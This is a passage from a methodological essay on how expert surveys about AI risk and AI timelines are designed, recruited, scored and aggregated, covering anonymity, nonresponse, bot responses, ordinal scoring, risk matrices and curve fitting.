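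Even so, experts and readers know roughly what "catastrophic" refers to. The scale also records uncertainty, because experts spread 100 points across the levels instead of choosing one. A single rating could have made two of the risks look identical. Competitive dynamics and dangerous AI capabilities had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of catastrophe and dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance.

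Dividing points also has a drawback. Partition dependence pulls answers towards an even split, which here means 20% for each of the five levels, including "catastrophic". The number of levels may therefore partly explain why 18 of the 24 risks were given at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they used a threshold of 800 million deaths, so layout is not the only difference between the scales.

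### Bins at a Harvard book talk

Researchers sometimes reuse a question but change the response format. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the AI Impacts question about whether future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The AI Impacts respondents typed in a number, while Kestin and Soares offered seven bins (the five bands from Kilian's form plus "under 5%" and "above 95%") and used the midpoints in their calculations.

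Before the event, the 89 audience members who completed both surveys gave a mean answer of 50.5% and a median in the 40–60% bin, far higher than the AI researchers' mean of 16.2% and median of 5% in 2023.

Rounding cannot have turned a belief of 5% into an answer near 50%, because 5% falls on the border between the two lowest bins and would become 2.5% or 12.5%. The bins may still have influenced people by suggesting what a normal answer was, since the middle option was "roughly a coin flip". Some people may also have chosen that option because they had no idea. Kestin and Soares asked separately how confident people were, and the average before the event was 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. Comparing the confidence of people who chose the middle option with everyone else's would show whether less confident people were more likely to choose it.

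But the comparison with the AI researchers cannot isolate any effect of the bins, because the two surveys differed in other ways. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their question included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which the original did not. The audience also answered more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable. Kestin and Soares mention all of these differences and do not attribute the gap to any one of them.

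The bins also make changes of mind harder to measure. Someone who moves from 41% to 59% during the talk stays in the same bin, while someone who moves from 59% to 61% appears to have moved 20 points. The recorded average rose by about six points, and 61% of people stayed in the same bin, though their views may have shifted within it.

Kestin and Soares could have isolated the effect of the bins by giving a random half of the audience a box for typing a number. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 129 answered the first survey. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 points, that sample would have been large enough to detect a difference of about 11 points or more.

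## Anonymity, recruitment and who answers

A promise of privacy affects both what people say and who agrees to answer. Researchers often promise anonymity when they can offer only confidentiality, which means they could link an answer to a person but promise not to disclose who gave it. They can also survey the same people over time as a panel, or publish opinions under people's names.

| Arrangement | What the researchers can link | What outsiders can link | Example |
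|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous form | Nothing, not even two answers from the same person on different forms | Nothing | Kilian's online forms |
| Confidential survey | Each answer to a known person | Nothing, if the researchers keep their promise | AI Impacts survey |
| Tracked panel | Each person's answers from every wave | Nothing, if the researchers keep the names private | LEAP |
| Named opinion | Everything | Everything | A signed article or public forecast |

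Kilian and colleagues quote the AI researcher Conor Leahy, who in 2022 put the chance of artificial general intelligence at 50% by 2030 and 99% by 2100. Because Leahy's name is attached to that forecast, anyone can remind him of it later, which isn't possible with the anonymous respondents to their survey.

The AI Impacts survey is confidential. Grace and colleagues told researchers that they would anonymise the results, but they sent private links and knew who had replied. Saeri and colleagues list many of their Delphi panelists as authors and thank others by name, but they removed names from the ratings, so readers can't tell who gave which rating. Some panelists chose not to be named.

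*Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* warns that full anonymity is difficult to achieve online. Even if the software stores no email address, a respondent's answers can identify them. Kilian's respondents included people at DeepMind and OpenAI. If a published table had shown one governance expert at OpenAI who expected an arms race, colleagues could probably have guessed who it was.

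### Honesty and care

Employees have good reasons to want anonymity. Someone at an AI company who says that today's safety techniques will fail on stronger systems is criticising their employer's product, and a journalist could report the answer as inside knowledge. Government analysts have to avoid seeming to speak for the government. Kilian and colleagues begin their paper with a disclaimer that its opinions are not the official position of their university, the intelligence agencies it names or the US government. A respondent who picks "very likely" from a menu can't add such a disclaimer.

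Researchers in other fields face the same problem. *Local problem solving in the Portuguese health examination survey* used an anonymous questionnaire so that staff could speak openly about their organisations and colleagues. The only personal detail it recorded was each person's type of job, so the researchers could not tell whether complaints came from one regional team or all seven.

In three studies with college students, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012, *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*) found that complete anonymity consistently made answers less accurate, though it sometimes increased embarrassing reports. Anonymous respondents have less reason to hide something embarrassing, but also less reason to think carefully, since nobody can hold them to their answers. Researchers have often taken it as a sign of honesty that people report more socially unacceptable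 attitudes and behaviour when they answer anonymously, but Lelkes and colleagues argue that the increase doesn't necessarily mean the reports are more accurate.

Later trials found smaller or less regular effects. In *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014) sent veterans a questionnaire about sexual assault and other trauma under three levels of privacy. The middle level produced the highest rate of reported sexual abuse, and disclosure did not rise steadily with privacy. Murdoch and colleagues suspected that the privacy conditions had affected who responded rather than how honestly they answered.

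Perneger, Cullati and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of numbering of return envelopes on participation, explicit refusals, and bias*, surveyed hospital doctors and nurses about regrets over patient care. They gave numbered return envelopes, which they could trace, to 1,100 people and unnumbered ones to 500. Numbering led to somewhat fewer replies and more outright refusals, but they found no strong evidence that it biased the answers.

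Nobody seems to have run such a trial on AI experts. The students, veterans and hospital staff were reporting facts about their own lives that they might want to hide. An expert who rates fast takeoff has no fact to recall and usually little to hide, so the loss of care under anonymity could easily outweigh the gain in honesty. The gain in honesty may outweigh the loss of care when the question is whether the expert's own employer takes safety seriously.

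In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested whether payment raised response rates to an AI Impacts survey. They offered $50 to a random 5% of their mailing list and nothing to another 5%, or about 1,000 people each. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. A similar trial could test the effect of anonymity by giving one group a confidential survey and the other a truly anonymous one. With groups of that size and response rates near 15%, a difference of about three percentage points would be distinguishable from chance.

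Such a trial could also measure how carefully people answer. In 2023, about 200 respondents made the logical error of giving a milestone a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one. If the anonymous group made this error more often, that would suggest it answered less carefully.

### What anonymity cost the Kilian survey

*AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian's call for participants on a public forum, offered the full survey and two short forms, one on likelihood and one on impact. Each short form took less than five minutes, and Kilian had no preference about which one people filled in. The short forms probably attracted some people who would not have spent ten minutes on a survey. But because the forms were anonymous, nobody can match a person's answers across the two.

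We therefore don't know exactly how many people took part. The total is between 79, if everyone who rated impact also rated likelihood, and 121, if no one rated both.

We also don't know whether the respondents who thought a fast takeoff likely were the most alarmed by it. Suppose half the respondents gave fast takeoff a likelihood of 70 and the other half gave it 20, for an average of 45. For impact, half gave 98 and half gave 78, for an average of 88. The people who gave 70 for likelihood could be the ones who gave 98 for impact or the ones who gave 78. The averages are the same either way, but in the first case the survey would have found a worried group and a relaxed one.

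Kilian could have asked people to invent a code word and type it on both forms. Some would have forgotten theirs, but Kilian could have matched everyone else's answers without names.

The worksheet had a different weakness, because anyone with access to the completed copies could probably see which account each one came from. According to the instructions in *AI Alternative Futures*, respondents copied the spreadsheet, gave it a made-up title such as "awesome_AI_thunderbolt" and saved it in a shared folder called "Completed_Worksheets". Google's file storage normally shows who owns a file, whatever its title.

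The folder also put the independence of the answers at risk. Kilian asked people not to overwrite other people's files, which suggests that participants could at least see those files. Someone unsure about inner alignment could have opened a few finished worksheets and followed the majority. Ten worksheets might then contain only six or seven independent opinions. Kilian and colleagues do not report how many answers came through the folder, so the effect could range from none to serious. A private upload link would have avoided both problems.

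### Duplicate and automated answers

An open anonymous form cannot stop people from answering twice. Someone who received Kilian's invitation at work might have seen the forum post weeks later and filled in the form again. Deliberate cheating was less likely, because the call offered no payment.

Payment attracts organised fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys. Some members were buying and selling worker accounts for Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Many respondents who seemed to be bots were people with poor English trying to earn money.

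Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys on its own. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), the agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading.

That result shows what an agent can do but not how many agents are answering surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 tests to a range of AI agents and to 211 people, whom they tested in person to be sure they were human. Five of the tests separated people from agents well. The best one detected unnatural typing, such as very few keystrokes or a perfectly even rhythm. Others used instructions in transparent text, which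 agents read but people don't see.

Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a CloudResearch service that recruits through MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger. One member of Rothschild's team works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found a low failure rate on Prolific, which supports the team's view, at least for that platform.

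A small survey with an open link may be more exposed to false entries than a platform that checks its members. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a Delphi survey that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. Twenty false entries spread over a month would be much harder to notice than a jump like that.

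Kilian's format would make detection even harder, because people who only choose from menus leave no typing to examine. Some other checks conflict with anonymity. *Unique and shared partner priorities for supporting engagement in knowledge mobilization* reports removing 486 fraudulent responses from an online survey after checking for repeated internet addresses, inconsistent answers and completion times under ten minutes. A researcher who has promised to record nothing about respondents cannot compare internet addresses, and a ten-minute minimum would flag everyone who finished Kilian's survey as quickly as Kilian hoped.

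Software that analyses the answers themselves cannot yet reliably detect AI-completed surveys. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that existing detectors did little better than chance when an AI agent had completed the whole survey. A new method that combines four behavioural cues raised the average score from 0.61 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

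The cost of running an agent offers some protection, though less for expert surveys. One specialist who knew all the tests built an agent that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, while human participants earned $1, so using it for the payment would have lost money. The AI Impacts survey pays $50, which would more than cover that cost. When the results may make headlines, someone could also send in false answers to make AI researchers look more or less worried, even without making a profit.

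Personal invitations give better protection than any of these tests. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that the threat seems much greater when an AI can sign up for a survey than when researchers have identified the participants beforehand. Kilian could have emailed a random single-use code to each person on the recruitment lists and then deleted the record of who received which. The codes would keep out uninvited respondents and duplicate responses, and could also link each respondent's likelihood and impact answers. Respondents would have to trust that the record had been deleted, and a code would not stop an invited expert from asking an AI system to supply all 92 ratings.

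### Whom Kilian reached

To recruit a wide range of respondents, Kilian and colleagues listed universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, and organisations that work on existential risk. They added machine-learning researchers for the technical questions, and risk analysts, including some in defence and intelligence, for the questions about impact. They also looked for respondents through AI alignment forums and existential risk conferences.

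Most of these places attract people who already think AI might be dangerous. The machine-learning researchers may have balanced them, but the paper does not show how many of those researchers answered. It also gives no response rate, and nobody could calculate one for the forum post because there is no count of the people who read it without answering.

The survey's language narrowed the pool of respondents further. Terms such as "compute overhang" and "mesa optimization" are familiar on alignment forums but may put off a researcher who works on, say, image recognition. In *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian wrote that the conditions should be fairly clear to anyone with "a concrete understanding and set of beliefs" about matters such as takeoff and race dynamics. People without settled beliefs had a reason to leave the survey, although their doubts would also have been informative.

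Respondents rated their own expertise in AI safety and governance as basic, intermediate or expert. Experts had to be actively working in AI alignment or risk, so a leading machine-learning engineer who had never worked on risk would rank below a new employee at a safety organisation. The worksheet used a different scale, from "unfamiliar" to "very familiar", for four subjects, so the analyst had to convert between the two.

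Kilian and colleagues report that people with basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings, while the intermediate and expert groups stayed closer to the average. They think this is because experience favours more moderate judgement. That may be right, but people who read the same forums and attend the same conferences also tend to agree, whether or not they are correct. Self-ratings of knowledge cannot separate these explanations. Asking respondents how long they had worked in the field and which community they mainly belonged to would have helped.

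The survey received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, and the mix of respondents probably changed too. Kilian and colleagues suggest that "what if" questions about impact come more naturally to people in policy and long-range risk analysis than to scientists. If so, the impact scores reflect policy people's views more, and scientists' views less, than the likelihood scores do. The gap between fast takeoff's likelihood score of 45 and its impact score of 88 might then partly reflect a difference between professions. A breakdown by profession could test this even without matched forms.

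### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

Grace and colleagues could calculate a response rate because they started from a list of about 21,800 names from six AI publication venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. That rate is normal for such a large mailing, but the opinions of the other 85% are unknown.

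If a share *r* of the people invited respond with an average answer of *a*, and the others would have averaged *b*, the average for everyone is

*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

The mean answer to the question about extinction from future AI advances was 16.2%. If nonrespondents would have averaged 8%, the mean for the whole group would be 0.15 × 16.2% + 0.85 × 8%, or about 9%. A larger mailing with the same response rate would not reduce this error.

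The team described the topic in its invitation emails only as the future of AI progress, to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. However, the emails also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so anyone curious could find out what to expect.

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Most of these traits were not significantly associated with forecasts about high-level machine intelligence, so correcting for them would probably not change the results much. The researchers could make this comparison only because the survey was not fully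 anonymous.

But opinions do not appear on a public web page. Two professors with the same job, country and citation count may differ greatly in how worried they are, and the worried one may be more willing to spend 16 minutes on the subject. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if that tenth had averaged 30% on the extinction question, leaving them out would lower the mean only from 16.2% to about 14.6%. This group alone can hardly explain the result, though milder interest could still have affected who replied.

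### Refusing the questions

Some people chose not to participate because of the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. Dietterich said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that "many of the questions are asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich wanted careful analysis of each risk instead of guesses that nobody had to justify.

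Katja Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. This defends the topic well but doesn't address the worry about who responds. If researchers who reject the premise refuse to take part, the survey will overstate how widely the field accepts it. Dietterich's complaint began "As in previous years", so a vague invitation could not have hidden the subject from him.

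In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them had shared Dietterich's objection and put the risk of extinction at zero, including them would have lowered the mean from 16.2% to about 13.8%. This is a rough limit on the effect of their not answering, and it does not account for people who recognised the organisers' names and never opened the link.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had a more ordinary reason for not responding. She told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract more junior people, and the citation figures suggest she was right. However, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely people thought extremely bad outcomes were. Mitchell also noted that the list left out the main conferences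 on AI ethics. Researchers who published only at those conferences were never invited, so comparing respondents with non-respondents cannot reveal that gap.

Selection is much stronger when the respondents come from a community built around the topic. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in existential-risk work gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The AI authors' medians for similar questions in 2023 were 5% to 10%. Some of the gap may reflect the more than two years of AI progress between the surveys, but most people at such a summit had chosen their careers because they took the risk seriously. One critic said that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos arguing for one of the priorities in the survey. The person who ran the survey accepted that the group was selected, but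 thought many had answered before reading the memos.

A survey like this is useful for learning what that community believes, as long as nobody presents it as the view of AI experts in general. Kilian's respondents fall somewhere between the two groups, but we cannot say where without knowing how many people were invited.

A vague invitation weakens this kind of selection, but it also means that people agree before they know what they will be asked. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. The organisers could keep the email vague and describe the questions on the first page, with an "I object to these questions" button beside the start button. Dietterich could then have objected with one click, and the organisers could have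 reported how many others did the same.

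## Turning answers into numbers

To turn ticked labels into one score for each condition, an analyst gives every label a number and averages the numbers. For fast takeoff, up to 79 answers such as "unlikely" and "even chance" became a likelihood score of 45. Assigning the numbers and averaging them both add assumptions that respondents never saw.

### What an average of labels assumes

Answers such as "unlikely", "even chance" and "likely" are *ordinal* data, meaning they have an order but the gaps between them are unknown. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, contrasts them with temperatures, which people can subtract, and with weights and probabilities, which they can also divide. "Likely" is not a multiple of "unlikely" in the way that a probability of 60% is twice a probability of 30%. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high risk"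 and "moderate impact", yet the calculation seems plausible once someone has written them as numbers.

A mean depends on the gaps between answer options, so the analyst has to choose their sizes. Using the midpoint of each printed band assumes that respondents followed the bands and that beliefs within a band centre on its middle. Numbering the labels 1, 2, 3 and so on assumes equal gaps. Sönning (2024), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, reports that applied researchers almost always use equal gaps, and that a systematic review of linguistics studies found virtually no other scoring methods.

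Which condition scores higher can depend on the numbers assigned to the answers. Suppose half the respondents call condition A "very likely" and half call it "unlikely". For condition B, half say "likely" and half say "even chance".

| Numbers for the five labels, from lowest to highest | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 12.5, 30, 50, 70, 87.5 (midpoints on Kilian's form) | 58.75 | 60 |
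| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 9 | 6 |

All three sets of numbers keep the labels in the right order, so the answers cannot show which set is correct. This matters little for likelihood, because the midpoints on Kilian's form are nearly evenly spaced and will rank most conditions as 1 to 5 would. Choosing numbers for impact is harder, because its labels had no percentages attached. If the worst label means many times more harm than the next one down, the doubling numbers in the last row may be closest to what respondents meant.

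Kilian and colleagues developed the impact scale themselves and drew the likelihood scale from MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit*. The text of their paper does not state the value given to each label on either scale. The toolkit defines "very unlikely to occur" as a range, 0–10%, so an analyst could reasonably score that label as 0, 5 or 10. In the worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian told respondents that their ratings would form a "risk-likelihood continuum", which requires someone to decide how far apart the five labels are.

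According to a medical editorial, *The use of raw scores from ordinal scales*, forcing scores into a fixed range such as 0–100 also distorts the intervals near its ends, so a small change in score there may understate a large real change. A respondent who already thinks an arms race would be disastrous has little room to record that a fast takeoff would be far worse.

An analyst can avoid converting answers to numbers by reporting the median label, which depends only on the order of the answer options. Grace and colleagues did this when they asked how likely it was that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "even chance (41–60%)".

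With 46 conditions and only five labels, many conditions would have the same median. An analyst who needs a finer ranking can check whether it depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. One condition scores at least as high as another under every numbering that keeps the labels in order if, at each label, at least as large a share of respondents placed it there or higher. Where that fails, the analyst can follow Labovitz, who applied twenty sets of numbers to ratings of occupational prestige. One set was evenly spaced, and a computer generated most of the others at random while keeping the categories in order. If a condition stays near the top under all such sets, its high rank is not due to the spacing of the numbers.

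### The case against scored risk matrices

Kilian's model grew out of the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. These grids have had critics for years, and Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats an example from Cox's work about two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds as something worse. The first leak therefore gets a medium priority and the second a high one, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week and the second loses ten.

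Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Matrices often put very different risks in the same cell. Cox found that when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random.

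Hubbard and Evans (2010) criticized scoring more broadly in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment*. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports Hubbard's finding that 75% of all responses on a five-point scale are 3 or 4. A scale used this way has little more than two working levels, and changing a risk's score by one point can move it past a large share of the others in the ranking.

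Only some of this applies to the Kilian survey. An average over dozens of people can take many more values than a single tick, so two conditions rarely tie. Cox's worst case doesn't show up in the ratings either, since average likelihood and average impact are weakly positively correlated across the 46 conditions, at about 0.16. But these ratings are opinions, and the real likelihoods and harms could be related quite differently. Averaging also can't restore a distinction that the labels never recorded. A respondent who expects an arms race to end in a trade war and one who expects a nuclear war might both tick the worst option.

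### Averages that add up to more than 100%

The average likelihoods add up to more than 1 in all 14 dimensions, from 1.36 for international governance to 2.16 for race dynamics. The total is 1.51 for the time bands (0.42, 0.66 and 0.43) and 1.88 for the takeoff conditions.

When respondents rate each condition independently, their ratings don't have to add up to 100%. The average rating also changes little with the number of conditions. Probabilities of mutually exclusive conditions would average at most 33 in dimensions with three conditions and 25 in those with four, but the ratings average 55 and 51. These averages fit judgements of plausibility better than probabilities.

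The score of 0.66 for advanced AI in 20 to 40 years is therefore a position on a scale, not a 66% probability. The other two bands scored 0.42 and 0.43, so respondents found the middle band the most credible of the three. Ratings can resemble probabilities but still be unusable as probabilities. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, has people rate their chances of living to a particular age from 0 to 10. *Risk Ratings that Do Not Measure Probabilities* reports that the answers share several properties with probabilities but differ from them in key respects.

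An analyst could bring the total to 100% by dividing each average by 1.51, which gives the middle band 44%, or by subtracting the same amount from each band.

| Time band | Published average | Divided by the total | Reduced by 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 20 years | 42 | 28% | 25% |
| 20 to 40 years | 66 | 44% | 49% |
| Greater than 40 years | 43 | 28% | 26% |

Division assumes that respondents inflated every band by the same factor, while subtraction assumes that they inflated every band by the same number of points. Both assume that the bands don't overlap and together cover every possibility, including that advanced AI never arrives. Nothing in the survey favors either method. The middle band leads under both, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

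An analyst who chooses division must still decide whether to rescale the answers before or after averaging them across respondents. Suppose one respondent rates the three bands 20, 40 and 20, and another rates all of them 90. Rescaling each person's answers first gives the middle band 50% and 33%, for an average of about 42%. Averaging first gives 37%, because the second respondent's ratings are larger and count for more. The paper publishes only averages, so readers can do only the second calculation.

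### The pull towards the middle

Some respondents tick boxes carelessly, and others have no idea what to answer. If their answers scatter evenly around 50, they pull every average towards 50. When a share *r* of respondents answers this way and everyone else averages *m*, the recorded mean is

(1 − *r*)*m* + 50*r*.

If 30% of respondents answer at random, a true mean of 20 becomes 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29, and a true mean of 80 becomes 71. The gap between the two conditions shrinks from 60 points to 42, though their order stays the same if both have the same share of random answers. Adding respondents would not fix this, because the new ones would include careless people too.

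The Kilian averages put a rough limit on how common such answers were. Fast takeoff averaged 88 for impact, so even if every careful respondent gave it 100, no more than about 24% could have been answering around 50. The likelihood averages set a looser limit. The highest is 78, for the United States or Western Europe developing advanced AI first, and by the same reasoning up to 44% of those answers could have been noise.

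But careless answers alone cannot explain the high totals. If careful respondents had given probabilities that added up to 100 and the rest had averaged 50 on every condition, no total could exceed 150 in a dimension with three conditions or 200 in one with four. Ten of the 14 dimensions exceed those limits.

The widely scattered ratings from respondents with basic knowledge did not necessarily distort the averages, because guesses that fall equally on both sides of an informed view cancel out. Guesses spread over the whole scale, however, pull the averages toward 50, whether the condition is an arms race or a lone inventor. Comparing the groups' averages for each condition would show which kind of scatter this was. If the basic group's averages were closer to 50 than the others', excluding that group would make the differences between conditions clearer.

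Krisper notes that people tend to avoid the extreme values of a scale, which may also make the experts' averages too close to the middle. An expert who is nearly certain that no lone developer will build the first advanced AI may still tick "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely", out of habit or professional caution.

An average near 50 can also come from careful respondents who disagree sharply. If 20 respondents score a condition 12.5 and another 20 score it 87.5, the mean is 50. The model would treat this condition the same as one that all 40 called an even chance. Publishing the number of ticks for each label would distinguish the two cases.

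### Fitting a curve to three answers

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey typed numbers, so the analysts did not have to assign values to answer labels. Each respondent gave three points per milestone, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Points from the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms could not be combined directly, so the analysts fitted a curve to each person's three points, then combined the curves to get a headline date.

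Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a family of curves often used for waiting times. The probability that the milestone has arrived after *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *u*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*u*) d*u*.

Here *k* controls the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For each respondent, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that minimise a *loss function*, a measure of how badly the curve misses the answers. The published analysis used the squared error,

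Σ (*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))²,

where *pᵢ* is the respondent's probability for year *tᵢ*.

A gamma curve fits the answers of 5, 20 and 50 years well. With *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 16.9, it reaches 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. But a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot generally pass through three points. If someone answers 40, 70 and 100 years, a gamma curve with *k* = 8 that reaches 50% at year 70 gives about 8% at year 40 and 85% at year 100, instead of 10% and 90%. Changing *k* to improve the fit at one of those years makes it worse at the other.

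Adamczewski argued in the 2024 reanalysis that squared error was the wrong loss function for this job. It treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, although near certainty five points can be the difference between a small doubt and almost none. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it more than 99.9%. In percentage points the miss is under ten, but it multiplies the odds by 777. Adamczewski judged that squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data, and preferred the log loss,

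−Σ [*pᵢ* log *F*(*tᵢ*) + (1 − *pᵢ*) log(1 − *F*(*tᵢ*))],

which penalises false certainty much more heavily.

Adamczewski then replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The fitting method is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public. The combined forecast hardly changed, probably largely because most of the original fits were already acceptable, though Adamczewski admits to not fully understanding why the effect is so small.

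### Combining the curves

An analyst can combine the curves by averaging everyone's probability for a given year or everyone's year for a given probability. Averaging years works badly because a few respondents typed enormous numbers. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the mean answer for a 10% chance was about 508,000 years, while the median was 40 years.

Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities. Adamczewski took the median, which gives the same curve whether one works with years or with probabilities. The two methods differ most when opinion is lopsided or split. For FAOL by 2040 or 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, so the mean is far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, respondents split into two camps, one near 0% and one near 100%. For 2500, most respondents are nearly certain that FAOL will have happened, but a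 sceptical minority keeps the mean well below the median. The median curve therefore starts lower than the mean curve and ends higher, which makes the group look more confident about the timing. Answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are also lopsided, but Adamczewski found no comparable split.

Some researchers recommend the *geometric mean of odds* instead. The odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The analyst multiplies the odds from *n* people, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. Adamczewski illustrates the difference with two pairs of forecasts.

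| Two forecasts | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The first forecaster's probability falls by a factor of ten between the rows, but the ordinary mean barely changes, while the geometric mean falls by more than two-thirds. The geometric mean's sensitivity helps if the forecaster has good reason to say 0.1% rather than 1%, but hurts if the forecaster is just overconfident.

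The method fails on the AI Impacts data because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. If even one person answers 0% and nobody answers 100%, the geometric mean is zero, whatever everyone else answers. Adamczewski tried capping the extreme answers first, but the result depended heavily on where the cap was. The ordinary mean resembled a geometric mean with forecasts below 10% raised to 10% and those above 90% lowered to 90%. Adamczewski considered that cap too severe because the survey included questions about the 10% and 90% points.

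### Adamczewski's combined forecast

Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL), which had given dates decades apart when analyzed separately. More people had answered about tasks, so Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers to give both questions equal weight.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
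| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The original method gives 2110 for a 50% chance of FAOL in Adamczewski's recalculation, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues reported.

The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the original curves. The early date comes mainly from the switch to the median, which is unaffected by how late the most sceptical respondents' dates are. Pooling the two questions cannot explain it, because the average of two curves always crosses 80% between them. Adamczewski rates the numerical effect of the switch to the median as high but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. Adamczewski has high confidence in the flexible curves but rates their effect as minimal. Pooling tasks and occupations also has a large effect, and Adamczewski is moderately confident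 in it.

AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced that the code is public, so a reader who disagrees with any of these choices can change them and run the analysis again. Most readers, however, will see only a headline. A forum post about the reanalysis was titled *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, although the experts' answers had not changed.

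Adamczewski is most confident about showing how far respondents disagree, a change that does not alter the combined curve. The narrow band around the average in the original charts represents uncertainty about the mean, so it shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, so Adamczewski's chart shades the middle half of respondents instead. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, that half ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance.

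## Combining conditions into scenarios

Averaging gives each condition a separate score, but a scenario combines many conditions. A fast takeoff means something different under strict international inspections than in an arms race. Kilian and colleagues used general morphological analysis to combine conditions into scenarios. The central step of that method is judging whether two conditions are compatible, and they largely replaced that judgement with arithmetic.

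### The method as Ritchey describes it

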